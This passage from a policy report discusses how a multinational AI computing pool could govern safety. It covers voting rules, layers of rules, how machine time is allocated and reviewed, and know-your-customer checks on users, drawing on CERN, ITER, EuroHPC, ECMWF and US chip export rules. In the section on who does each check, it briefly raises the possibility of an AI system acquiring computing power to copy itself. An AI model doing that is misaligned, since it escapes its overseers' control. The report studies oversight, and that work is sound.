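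Europe hosts ITER and has taken on heavy obligations as a result. It provides free land, roads that can carry the largest components, and an international school for the children of staff. It must also install a power supply that can deliver 120 megawatts continuously and up to 500 megawatts in pulses. By comparison, the example pool would need about 56 megawatts if each H100-equivalent used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Europe cannot withdraw from the project, although the other members can after ten years, and France must eventually dismantle the reactor with money from a fund that ITER builds up while it operates. In return, Europe gets the site and its jobs, and the council needs Europe's agreement for any decision on health, safety or licensing.

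That last power would be risky in an AI facility. It makes sense for radiation, which would harm the host's population first, but a released model can do harm anywhere, and a host with a strong national AI company might veto stricter testing. The host's special say should therefore cover the building, the electricity supply and local emergencies, but not the rules on models.

Switzerland has fewer special powers as CERN's host. The convention could not take effect until Switzerland ratified it, and Switzerland would have to wind up the organisation if the members dissolved it, but the council can move the headquarters to another of CERN's laboratories by a two-thirds vote. EuroHPC spreads the benefits of hosting by making a country that wins one large machine wait five years before it can compete to host another. The host country or consortium pays the costs that the EU does not cover and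 receives the machine time left after the EU takes its share.

Founders of an AI facility should also close gaps in the older treaties. The CERN Convention leaves each country's immigration law untouched, and a host could use the same exception to keep out a foreign evaluator. The convention also lets members withhold information for security reasons, which a member of the AI facility could use to conceal who controls one of its laboratories. ITER's members don't have to transfer technology if that would breach their own export controls. If a member of the AI facility makes chips or essential parts for them, the others should at least ask for advance notice before it stops deliveries.

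### Who can weaken a safety rule

Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, however much it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, but new programmes, the appointment of a Director-General and the scale of contributions need two-thirds of all members. Members generally cannot vote on programmes they take no part in. That rule works for a particle accelerator, but a country that declined to help train a frontier model would still be exposed to its misuse. All members of an AI facility should therefore have a vote on the safety rules for every programme.

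ITER's council needs unanimity to choose a Director-General, set the total budget, change how members share the costs, or adopt a policy on the spread of sensitive technology. On most other matters its members seek consensus and, failing that, hold a vote weighted to reflect their contributions. On EuroHPC's governing board the Commission holds half the votes and cannot split them, so nothing passes without it. The states' shares of the other half depend on the type of decision. They have equal votes on conditions of access to the EU's machine time, the closest equivalent to the rules discussed here, and at least half of them must agree. Their votes are weighted by their payments on decisions to buy or dispose of a particular machine, and a proposal needs 75 per cent of the total. The EU has since adjusted the voting rights for gigafactories (Council of the European Union, 2025).

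Suppose A and B, which both have large AI companies, propose to exempt small models from tests for biological dangers. The table shows which members could pass or block the exemption if all six vote.

| Voting rule | A group that can pass the change | A group that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| One state one vote, four of six | C, D, E and F, with 45% of the cost | D, E and F, with 25% |
| Votes by contribution, more than half | A and B, with 55% | A and C, with 50% |
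| Votes by contribution, at least two-thirds | A, B and C, with 75% | A and F, with 35% |
| Four of six members and two-thirds of contributions | A, B, D and F, with 70% | Any three members, or A and any other |
| Unanimity | All six | Any one, even F, with 5% |

A and B can pass the exemption alone if votes are weighted by contribution and a simple majority is enough. If each state has one vote, they need two more members, whom they might win over by offering machine time. But equal votes would also let the four smaller contributors weaken a rule against the wishes of A and B.

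Copying CERN's two-thirds rule would add little in a pool of six members, because a simple majority and a two-thirds majority both require four votes. The two rules differ only when members are absent or abstain. If four members attend, three can pass a proposal by a simple majority of those present, but two-thirds of all members is still four.

Requiring unanimity makes bad safety rules as hard to change as good ones. If the biological tests turned out to be too easy, A could veto harder ones. Members could avoid this by making it easier to tighten rules than to relax them. They might require four members with two-thirds of the contributions to weaken a rule, but any four members to strengthen it. C, D, E and F could then abuse the lower threshold to hold up a rival's project, so a stricter rule might expire after 90 days unless confirmed by the majority needed to weaken one. Some changes,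 such as replacing one test with another, may strengthen a rule in one respect and weaken it in another. The safety authority should decide which procedure applies to them, because the council would be tempted to choose the easier one.

### Three layers of rules

Even a good voting rule fails if the members put a technical detail in a document they can hardly ever change. CERN's council recommended amendments to the organization's convention in December 1967, but every member had to accept them in writing, and they took effect only in January 1971. By contrast, the council can amend the Financial Protocol, an annex to the convention, by a vote of two-thirds of all members, and changes it adopted on 22 December 1970 took effect 26 days later.

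A three-year delay would make a limit on training runs obsolete, because the capacity of the largest AI site would grow almost fortyfold in that time at its recent rate. The founders of an AI facility should therefore divide its safety rules into three layers.

| Layer | Who can change it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | All members, by ratification | Purpose and forbidden uses; independence and powers of the safety authority; evaluators' right of access; majorities for changing safety rules |
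| Council rules | The council, with a larger majority for weakening than for tightening | Risk tiers and FLOP thresholds; standards for know-your-customer checks; security levels; conditions for releasing weights |
| Technical annexes | The operator, with the safety authority's consent to any relaxation | Current test questions; monitoring software; format of activity records; security settings |

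The treaty should contain the rules that members will be most tempted to break when a valuable model is at stake. If the council could abolish the safety authority by an ordinary vote, the authority would hesitate to hold back a model that most members wanted. Evaluators also need protection from their own governments. Both CERN's and ITER's treaties forbid staff to take instructions from any government, and an AI facility could extend the same rule to evaluators. The founders should be more careful about copying CERN's purpose clause. Its ban on military work may suit some of them, but the clause also requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. If a court treated a trained model as a result, the same wording could oblige the facility to release the model's weights.

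Council rules suit choices that are partly political and need revision every year or so. One example is the size above which a training run faces extra checks. That threshold depends on technical evidence and on how much risk and delay the members will accept. Elected governments should answer for that choice, but they should not have to meet every time the operator needs to block a new method of attack.

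For this reason the operator needs authority over the technical annexes. ITER is only a partial precedent, because its Director-General submits supplementary technical documents but the council adopts them. CERN's council can delegate wider powers to a Director-General by a vote of two-thirds of all members. An AI facility's council could use such a power to let the operator act within fixed limits. If evaluators discovered that users had learned the answers to a biological test, the operator could then replace the questions the same day.

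The lowest layer could also undermine the others. A treaty may require tests on every dangerous model, but an operator that can define "dangerous" can exempt any model it likes. Definitions and pass marks therefore belong in the council's rules, even when they look technical. The operator should report each change it makes to all members, and the safety authority should be able to reverse it immediately. Otherwise, a busy operator may remove an inconvenient check for sound practical reasons without the council noticing that a safety rule has changed.

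## Dividing machine time among members and users

The founding documents settle what each member pays and how it votes, but not which laboratory or company uses the machine at a given time. Shared facilities usually allocate time by scientific merit, by a formula based on payments, or by order of application, and many combine these methods. The method matters for safety because reviewers who read each proposal may notice a dangerous one, whereas a formula only gives each member a number of hours.

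### Merit review at CERN and the light sources

CERN allocates its beams by reviewing proposed experiments, and its member states do not own shares of them. Scientists submit a proposal to a committee of ten to fifteen experts and a chairperson, which makes a recommendation. According to CERN's *Research Board*, the Research Board then makes the decision and sets the accelerator schedules. CERN's *Membership Criteria* lists the head of the health, safety and environment unit as a member of the board.

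Payment can still determine who may compete for machine time. ISOLDE, CERN's facility for beams of radioactive nuclei, has its own group of paying countries and institutes. According to CERN's *Submission INTC Documents*, at least one leader of every ISOLDE proposal must come from this group, though scientists from elsewhere can join as partners. The standard fee is 60,000 Swiss francs a year and has not changed since the 1960s, according to the minutes of ISOLDE's *103rd ISCC Meeting* (2025). The fee does not buy a fixed amount of time. Users requested about 1,200 shifts for 2025, while ISOLDE delivered about 425 for physics in 2024.

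Safety clearance is a separate step that follows scientific approval. For short experiments at two of its accelerators, CERN's *PS / SPS Temporary Experiments* requires teams to declare their hazards and finish installing their equipment before a safety officer inspects it. Any significant change after the inspection cancels the clearance. An AI facility could copy this rule. A group cleared to train a model on protein structures would need a new clearance if it later added data on viruses.

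Devine (2024) told CERN's users in *Feedback from the EP Safety Office for 2024* that the office granted 172 clearances that year. Every team dealt with the inspectors' remarks before its beam time began. That may reflect good preparation or lenient inspectors, and the figures cannot show which. Devine also warned that the office would shrink from six people to four in 2025, and that three planned experiments with hydrogen targets would take up much of their time. An AI facility could similarly run short of evaluators even if it had plenty of chips.

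CERN's managers can also take back time they have already scheduled. After repeated contamination in one part of ISOLDE, they suspended work there in 2024. They lifted the suspension late that year, after approving new procedures, but reimposed it in April 2025 when the first experiment had another incident. ISOLDE had to cancel a few scheduled experiments. Approvals also expire. During the accelerators' long shutdown, ISOLDE will cancel all outstanding shifts, and scientists will have to submit new proposals (ISOLDE 2025). Expiry would be useful in an AI facility, where a project approved two years ago may have passed a test that is now too easy.

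CERN's clearances cover dangers to people on the site, such as fire, gas and radiation, but not what somebody might do with the results, which is the main concern with a trained model. An AI facility can therefore use CERN's procedure but has to write its own questions.

Light sources, which produce intense X-rays for studying materials, also allocate time by merit. At MAX IV in Sweden, reviewers score each proposal, and the highest-scoring ones get time. In the spring 2026 call, MAX IV accepted 177 of 497 proposals. The average score was 3.67, and the average cut-off was 3.94.

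Some light sources that several countries finance, such as the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility in Grenoble, adjust their allocations for fair national return, trying to avoid a lasting imbalance between what a country pays and the time its scientists receive. This keeps governments willing to pay, but it could put pressure on a safety authority. If evaluators rejected two large projects from country B, B would fall behind on its return and its ministers would complain. The facility could avoid this by letting B use the same hours for other projects, so that B would not lose time when a project was refused.

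Research at ITER will not start until 2034, so there is no evidence from it yet on how well any method of dividing time works. Its members have agreed to share knowledge and intellectual property instead. If an AI facility did the same with a jointly trained model, F would pay 5 per cent of the cost and receive the whole model. But six copies of the weights would give thieves six targets, so members might prefer to use the model on the facility's own machines.

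### The weather centre's formula

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation with a supercomputer in Bologna, divides its members' time by formula. Under ECMWF's *Guidelines on Distribution of Computer Resources* (2025), at least a quarter of the supercomputer goes to the member states. Up to 10 per cent of that share can go to special research projects, and the centre divides the rest among the members, 35 per cent equally and 65 per cent in proportion to their payments. According to an ECMWF brochure (2022), the centre used another quarter of the machine for its forecasts and half for its own research.

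Members get their time free and should spread it evenly over the year. When the machine is very busy, the centre can limit a member to twice its monthly share. The centre can also use any time the members leave unused. It keeps half the capacity of the chips it bought in 2024 for machine learning, gives members a quarter for their own use and puts the last quarter into a joint pilot project.

The director of the applicant's national weather service must endorse each request for a special project. ECMWF's staff and scientific advisers then consider the project's scientific and technical quality and whether it needs the computing time requested. The council approves the final list in December. ECMWF's *Special Project application* limits each project to 8 per cent of the time available for such projects and requires annual reports, which count when the same scientist applies again.

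These checks exist mainly to ration computer time. Under ECMWF's *Guidelines for the Handling of Applications from Member States for Computer Time*, as its council amended them in December 2025, the scientific advisory committee examines the science only if applicants request more time than is available. That is reasonable for weather research, but a safety review could not depend on demand, because low demand does not make a dangerous project safer.

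The formula also leaves most of the members' time outside central review. If special projects take their full 10 per cent, the other 90 per cent goes to national weather services, which decide how to use it. This causes little concern at a weather centre, whose users mostly run weather and climate models, but the users of a general AI facility would be much more varied.

### Dividing the example pool's hours

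Suppose the members of the six-country pool first reserve 10 per cent of its 300 million accelerator-hours a year for capability evaluations and safety research. That is 30 million hours, the same as setting aside 4,000 of the pool's 40,000 H100-equivalents, and it leaves the members 270 million hours to divide.

If they divide these hours by payment alone, A gets 81 million and F gets 13.5 million. Under the weather centre's 35/65 rule, they would share 94.5 million hours equally and divide 175.5 million in proportion to payment. Each member would receive 15.75 million hours plus its payment percentage of the 175.5 million. For F, that is 15.75 + 0.05 × 175.5, or about 24.5 million.

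| Member | Share of the cost | By payment alone (million hours) | 35% equally, 65% by payment (million hours) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 81.0 | 68.4 | −16% |
| B | 25% | 67.5 | 59.6 | −12% |
| C | 20% | 54.0 | 50.9 | −6% |
| D | 10% | 27.0 | 33.3 | +23% |
| E | 10% | 27.0 | 33.3 | +23% |
| F | 5% | 13.5 | 24.5 | +82% |

Any member that pays less than a sixth of the cost gains from the 35/65 rule. A pays six times as much as F but gets only 2.8 times as many hours, and might reasonably ask why it should subsidise the others. Supporters of the rule could answer that small members have little reason to join unless they get enough time for at least one serious project. The members could also give A more hours by sharing a smaller part of the time equally.

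Neither formula is inherently safer, but the 35/65 rule gives F nearly twice as much computing time, and F may have the fewest people to check what its users do with it. As the members divide the hours more equally, they can rely less on each country to check its own users.

The facility should set aside the evaluators' reserve before calculating national shares. If evaluators got only the time left over, a member with a late project would always want some of it. The weather centre protects its daily forecasts by running them on a strict schedule, and evaluators need similar protection because several models may finish training in the same week. For the rest of the year, evaluators may need far fewer than 4,000 H100-equivalents. Other users could borrow the spare chips if they agreed to return them at short notice.

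ECMWF's monthly limit would be useful too. With 81 million hours a year, A's monthly share is 6.75 million, so a limit of twice that share would be 13.5 million. A training run of 70 million hours, which would take twelve weeks on the whole machine, would take more than five months under the limit. The other members could keep working, and evaluators would have more time to test the model before training ended. The disadvantage is that a pool founded to build frontier models would take longer to build them.

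### How EuroHPC's AI Factories grant time

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) has set up AI Factories, which combine supercomputers suited to AI with data, training and expert help. They measure machine time in GPU-hours. GPUs are the most common kind of AI chip, so a GPU-hour is the same as an accelerator-hour. The track for companies has three access modes: Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale.

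An applicant must first show that it is located in an EU country or in one associated with certain EU programmes, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025). A company's location does not reveal who controls it. Start-ups and other small and medium-sized companies get the time free. Larger companies can pay for it, according to *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* from LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland.

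Playground is for beginners and small tests. The applicant asks for one machine for one, two or three months and briefly explains why the project fits the call. According to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), staff take applications in order of arrival and check only whether the applicant is eligible and the project is technically feasible. They do not compare projects. Successful applicants can get access within two working days.

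Fast Lane is for companies that already know how to use a supercomputer. They can request up to 50,000 GPU-hours for at most three months, again on a single machine. Staff handle these requests in order of arrival too, and EuroHPC JU promises approval within four working days in *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. A company that used all its hours over three months would keep about 23 chips running continuously. That is little computing power by the standards of frontier AI, but it may be enough to train an existing open-weight model further on dangerous material. A limit in H100-equivalent hours would treat users of older and newer machines more equally.

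Large Scale access covers requests for more than 50,000 GPU-hours and lasts up to a year, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. Applicants can submit at any time, but experts start evaluating applications only after a cut-off date, and EuroHPC JU sets two of these a month. Large Scale is the only one of the three modes in which applications compete on quality. However, companies that have won an award from the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, an EU programme that finances promising start-ups, skip the evaluation and go to the front of the queue.

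A separate track for AI in science is open to universities, public authorities and companies in EU-funded research. LUMI describes it as emphasizing ethical AI, but the three criteria in EuroHPC JU's call for proposals are excellence; innovation and impact; and quality of implementation. Reviewers could raise a safety concern under the last two, but the headings don't require them to. Projects that already have EU research funding skip this evaluation.

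EuroHPC's public descriptions of the company modes do not mention a safety review. Each call has its own terms of reference, which can add conditions, but staff who have two or four days and no panel of experts cannot investigate much. Afterwards, AI Factory users generally have to acknowledge the facility in their publications, contribute to public events and submit a report. These duties help EuroHPC show that it has spent public money well, but they do not give evaluators the right to examine the model.

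EuroHPC can set extra conditions for applicants. For its Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition for up to 2.5 per cent of its computing capacity for a year, applicants had to be under EU control and commit to complying with the EU's AI Act. According to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, they also had to promise open science and broad access to the resulting models. That promise could cause problems if a test later found that a model gave serious help with cyberattacks, so the facility should make any duty to publish depend on passing the tests.

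### Time that members hand out themselves

Central reviewers see only part of the work on Europe's shared supercomputers. EuroHPC JU manages 35 per cent of the capacity of its smaller machines and up to 50 per cent of the larger ones, according to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The host country or consortium allocates the rest through national bodies, which have their own procedures.

In Norway, a national committee allocates the country's supercomputer time, including its time on international machines. Before it decides, a working group examines the resources requested, the software and whether the project is feasible, according to Sigma2 (2026), the company that manages Norway's national supercomputing. At IT4Innovations, the Czech national centre, two reviewers score some applications from zero to five on scientific, computational and institutional readiness (*Evaluation guidelines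 for institutional and community access applications*). Both procedures seem sensible ways to avoid wasting an expensive machine, but neither lists safety as a separate criterion.

If the members of the example pool handed out all 270 million hours themselves, common reviewers would see only the 30 million hours in the reserve. If the members copied the weather centre and kept 10 per cent for common projects, the reviewers would see another 27 million hours and miss 243 million. Under EuroHPC's division, they would miss between 135 million and 175.5 million hours.

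National allocation would also undo the benefit of common rules. A laboratory that the common reviewers had refused could ask F for national hours on the same machine. Or it could ask C, D and E for 5 million hours each and combine the results, and none of the three would know it was approving part of a 15-million-hour project. A member might also have reasons not to look closely, for example if the applicant were its national AI company.

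All of this can happen in good faith, because a national committee asked to find the best science will choose projects on that basis. The operator will then receive a list of projects and hours from a member that has paid for the time, and if no rule allows it to refuse, it will probably run the projects.

The founders can prevent this by applying the safety rules to all machine time, whoever grants it. The European Commission's proposal for the EuroHPC regulation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569* (2020), defines access time as computing time "made available to a user or a group of users". A founding treaty could use a similar definition and require a safety clearance before any access time begins, which would cover national hours from the start. Adding the rule later would be much harder, because every member would have to give up a freedom its laboratories had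 come to rely on.

There are good reasons to let members choose the projects that use their hours. Members have paid for the hours, some projects may be confidential, and a national committee probably knows its own universities better than a foreign official does. These are weaker reasons to let each member set its own safety standard, because a released model can harm people in all six countries. ISOLDE's scientists come from many institutions, which remain responsible for their own people, but all the scientists work under rules that CERN's safety unit writes for the whole laboratory.

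The pool could divide the decision in the same way. F would choose which of its laboratories gets its 24.5 million hours, and the safety authority would decide only whether the project met the common conditions. For a confidential project, a few of the authority's staff could see the full application, while the other members saw only its size and risk tier. The operator would keep one register of all grants so it could total what each laboratory had received from different members.

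Members should not be able to avoid the rule by trading hours. If D sold 10 million hours to A, A's project would need the same clearance as if A had used its own time. Trading lets a small member save up for a large project or recover some of its costs, but the safety authority has to know who will use the machine.

### Speed and depth of review

EuroHPC takes much longer to decide on applications in some access modes than in others. The table combines EuroHPC's descriptions of the AI Factory modes with the 2026 timetable that IT4Innovations publishes for applicants. Regular and Extreme Scale are EuroHPC's modes for large computing projects of all kinds.

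| Access mode | Length of the grant | Time to a decision | Main review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Up to 3 months | 2 working days | Eligibility and technical check |
| Fast Lane | Up to 3 months | 4 working days | In order of arrival |
| Large Scale | Up to 1 year | Review begins at one of two monthly cut-offs | Panel of experts |
| AI for Science | 6 months | Within 1 month of the deadline | Technical and peer review |
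| Regular | 12 months | Within 4 months of the deadline | Peer review |
| Extreme Scale | 12 months | Within 6 months of the deadline | Peer review, then approval by the governing board |

A company that has to wait six months for approval may find that a competitor has already released a better model, or it may rent chips from a commercial provider that asks fewer questions. If it goes elsewhere, the shared facility loses both the user and the chance to check the work, so quick approval has some safety value.

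However, a slow decision does not necessarily mean a careful safety review, because reviewers for the longer routes spend much of their time comparing the scientific value of proposals. A safety reviewer does not need that comparison and can start work on the day a proposal arrives. If the two reviews ran in parallel, many applicants would wait no longer than they do now. The safety authority would then need only a short final check before the run started, to confirm that the plan had not changed.

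A small staff can also review large projects thoroughly. If the pool gave out its 270 million hours in grants of 50,000, it would make 5,400 grants a year. Assuming a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, one hour of safety review per grant would require three or four people, and ten hours would require 34. If the pool instead made 54 grants of 5 million hours, three or four people could spend 100 hours on each. Small requests are harder to handle because they are too numerous for long reviews and occasionally dangerous.

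The facility could keep the four-day promise for most applicants but send a request to a specialist if the form contains certain answers, such as a plan to use data on pathogens. Some applicants will lie, so the operator would still have to check who they are and watch what they run. But a false answer would at least give the operator clear grounds to end the grant.

The exemptions from scientific evaluation need more care. The winner of an innovation award can reasonably skip a second review of its business idea, but the experts who judged that idea may not have considered whether its model could help someone break into a hospital's network. If the facility made the safety check part of the scientific evaluation, exempt users would skip it too. A separate safety clearance would ensure that they are still checked.

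Members also have to decide what happens when the safety staff miss the deadline for reviewing a request for machine time. If late requests were approved automatically, dangerous projects would be most likely to get through when staff were busiest. Blocking every late request could let a small backlog stop hundreds of harmless projects, and members would soon demand weaker checks. The pool could let small requests start automatically after four days unless a reviewer had flagged them, and make large ones wait for a written answer. It should also publish waiting times so that members can see when the safety authority needs more staff.

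## Checking who the users are

A reviewer cannot judge a request for machine time without knowing who made it. EuroHPC checks where a company is located, but that does not establish who made the request. Banks have far more experience with know-your-customer checks than computing centres do, and their results have been mixed.

### From banks to computing providers

American law requires banks to identify each customer, look harder at risky ones, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. Banks must also find a customer's beneficial owners, the people who really own or control it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, write that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks followed them. Reports rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston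 in 1985. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some people divided their money into smaller sums. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime.

Banking also offers a precedent for applying one standard in several countries. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments set up in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations for its members to write into their own laws, and names countries whose controls are weak. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022.

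When Egan and Heim wrote, American cloud providers had no duty to verify who rented their chips. They proposed bank-style checks on any customer whose total computing would reach roughly the level used to train GPT-4. Providers bill by the accelerator-hour, so they could see who was approaching that level without reading anyone's code or data. In the six-country pool, that level would be about 14 million accelerator-hours. No more than about 20 projects a year could reach it, so the pool would need to start checking at a much lower level.

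*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a wider role for computing providers. They would secure their customers' models, record how much computing power each customer used, verify customers' identities and some facts about their work, and in some cases refuse service. The proposal depends on many countries adopting it, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. It built on a 2023 US executive order that called for providers to identify their foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the US government has since approached the problem mainly through chip export controls.

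Commercial practice still falls short of the banking model. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 survey of ways to govern the use of finished models, describes how large AI platforms authenticate accounts and trace requests back to them. It distinguishes this from a full know-your-customer check. A platform can tell that two requests came from the same account without knowing who owns the company behind it.

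### Who does each check

Suppose a start-up in country D asks to use some of D's computing hours. The operator has its legal seat in A, and the machines are in C. The laws of all three countries may apply, and no single party has all the evidence. The table combines the checks that Egan and Heim recommend with one possible way to divide the work.

| Check | What it should establish | Who does it |
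|---|---|---|
| Identity | Registration, legal form, directors, and identity documents for key people | D's national contact office, using D's company register |
| Beneficial owner | Who owns or controls the start-up, through any chain of companies | D's office; the operator traces owners outside D |
| Sanctions and export controls | Whether the start-up, its owners or its staff are on a restricted list | The operator |
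| Stated purpose | What the start-up will run, and whether the request fits that plan | The operator's technical staff |
| Source of funds | Who finances the start-up and the project | D's office, with bank or grant records |
| Closer check for a large request | Whether the team, premises and plan are real | The safety authority, with help from D's office |
| Repeat check | Whether owners, staff or purpose have changed | The operator, every year and after any reported change |
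| Records | Who received time, who did not, and why | The operator keeps them; the safety authority can inspect them |
| Reports to authorities | Suspected breaches of the law | The operator reports to C's authorities and tells the safety authority |

D's office has the best access to the evidence, but it may want its own start-up to succeed. The operator should therefore repeat a sample of D's checks, and all of them when the request is large. It should also confirm that a real company or institution stands behind the account. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of an AI system trying to acquire computing power for itself, for example to copy itself.

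Ownership is harder to establish than identity. Under the American definition that Egan and Heim cite, a beneficial owner either holds at least 25 per cent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The member countries need to apply both tests. An investor who owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 40 per cent of a start-up has an indirect stake of only 24 per cent, but may still decide what the start-up does.

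The members also have to agree which sanctions lists count. If the operator used all six members' lists, A could exclude a rival company based in D by adding it to A's list. If the operator used only the host's list, its directors might break A's law. The pool could make three sets of lists binding: those of the country where the operator has its seat, those of the host state, and those that the chip contracts impose. Any other member that objected to an applicant would have to give its evidence to the safety authority.

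Egan and Heim concede that providers will struggle to verify a customer's stated purpose, partly because some sell "confidential" services that prevent them from seeing the customer's data. But the operator can compare the stated purpose with the hardware the customer requests. For example, a start-up that wants to run a small finished model has no obvious need for thousands of closely connected chips.

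EuroHPC gives small companies free computing time, so an operator checking their source of funds may have no payment to trace, a problem that banks and commercial clouds do not have. The operator has to ask instead who pays the company's salaries and who will own the model. Egan and Heim treat unclear funding as a sign of high risk and suggest that a customer who cannot explain it could lose access. Many young companies have complicated investment arrangements for innocent reasons, so the operator should give them a chance to explain before cutting off access.

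If an organisation is sold a week after its yearly check, the pool might not find out until the next one. The contract should therefore require users to report a new owner or project leader within a few days. The pool should also keep identity files and records of grants and refusals for several years, though it need not keep users' data that long. Investigators may learn about a front company long after AI companies would normally have deleted their logs. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to look for abuse for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. Google's standard period is 90 days.

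### What shared supercomputers already do

European supercomputing centres already screen users, mainly because of sanctions and export controls on dual-use goods. The rules of Sweden's national supercomputing organisation, NAISS (2026), allow people to use its machines only while they are in the EU or one of about ten other countries, including Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. A Swedish professor at a conference in India therefore cannot log in. The rules also forbid using a VPN, which can hide a user's location, to connect from a sanctioned territory.

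NAISS generally looks at what people do, where they are and which organisation they belong to, rather than their citizenship. An Iranian doctoral student at a Swedish university can therefore qualify, while a Swede working for a sanctioned institute cannot. Users also promise not to send AI models, weights or results to restricted countries or organisations, and NAISS advises them to ask their own institution's lawyers before sharing data that may be dual-use.

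CSC's *Export restrictions and sanctions* (2025) sets similar terms for users in Finland, where CSC runs the LUMI supercomputer. If CSC has reason to suspect that a user is breaching export restrictions or sanctions through its services, Finnish law requires it to tell the foreign ministry's export control unit. It must also report suspected crimes to the police. NAISS says only that it may report its suspicions, but its list of possible recipients is longer and includes the Swedish security service and authorities in the user's home country.

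A duty to report suits a shared facility better than a choice, because an operator that can choose will be reluctant to report a laboratory from a country that pays 30 per cent of its budget. Both centres may also tell the user's home organisation, and CSC may tell the project manager, who could be the suspect. The pool's operator should therefore consult the investigating authority before telling anyone else.

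Both centres rely heavily on declarations. By opening an account or applying for a project, users confirm that they are not on a sanctions list and have no forbidden affiliations. At CSC the project manager must ensure that no project member is on a list, while NAISS asks project leaders to take "reasonable steps" to ensure this. NAISS may also screen users, organisations and the places they connect from. Requiring a declaration will not stop someone who is willing to lie, but it gives the centre a reason to act later if the declaration proves false.

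CINECA, the Italian centre that runs the EuroHPC machine Leonardo, uses a different test. It says in its policy that it may restrict access by citizens of certain countries, so a scientist allowed on another European machine could be barred from Leonardo. CINECA also bans uses that the EU's AI Act forbids, and makes usernames strictly personal. When users leave their institution, the project leader decides whether they can keep working. In a shared AI facility, the operator should check the new employer before they continue.

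The European Commission has a much lighter system for its research cloud, the EOSC EU Node. Users log in through their home institution, which vouches for them, and they cannot use social-media accounts. The Commission's *EOSC EU Node User Access Policy* gives 2,000 credits every 90 days to people whose institutions, in the EU or an associated country, list them as faculty. That is enough for five days on a virtual machine with one GPU, which hardly justifies a search for beneficial owners.

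The same policy would be too loose for a large machine. A user in the tier below can move up automatically by using at least 70 per cent of their allotted credits in two consecutive periods. Members of the higher tier can create groups and invite anyone with a recognised login, including people from countries that would not qualify on their own. Invitees cannot start new services, but they get access to the group's existing ones. An AI facility could copy the login system for small projects but should check every person who joins a large project.

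### The conditions that come with American chips

The Swedish and Finnish centres, NAISS and CSC, also apply American export controls and sanctions because, they say, their contracts with US suppliers require it. A pool that buys American chips would accept similar terms, even if none of its members had voted for them.

Those terms became stricter in November 2026. The US government had long controlled chip sales more tightly than chip rentals. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Commerce Department said in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity over a network did not fall under its export rules. A company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent time on one in another country.

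The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. The bureau runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, and its rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The rule also covers indirect access, but it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

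Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That is under 2 per cent of the six-country pool and well below F's share of 2,000. The threshold applies to capacity rather than hours of use, so even a fairly short run could apparently exceed it. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre, so the pool could not avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites.

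The rule also applies when a data centre's customers change after the chips have arrived. Suppose a start-up in E is using 1,000 H100-equivalents when a Chinese company buys it. The operator would then need a licence to keep serving the start-up, even though neither it nor the chips had moved. The operator therefore has to trace who owns its customers, even if the pool's own safety rules don't require it. The 90-day deadline for licences applies to data centres that were already serving such customers when the rule appeared.

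The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, except for companies with an American headquarters or parent. Washington can add countries to this list, and the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. Careless checks by one member could therefore hurt the whole pool. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, has warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

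These conditions may change again soon, because the rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and its successor never enforced. Chips that last five years could easily outlast several such policies, so suppliers' conditions belong in the technical annexes. If a new condition conflicted with the treaty, for example by excluding scientists from a member country, the council would have to decide whether to accept the chips.

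Congress may add to the rules. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). IAPS says in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the bill would confirm the bureau's legal authority over remote access, which existing law leaves unclear. The institute thinks the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November. A separate proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

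Even together, these measures would fall far short of a general know-your-customer scheme, because they are aimed at customers from particular countries. An operator could follow all of them and still rent chips to a European company with dangerous plans.

### How applicants get round the checks

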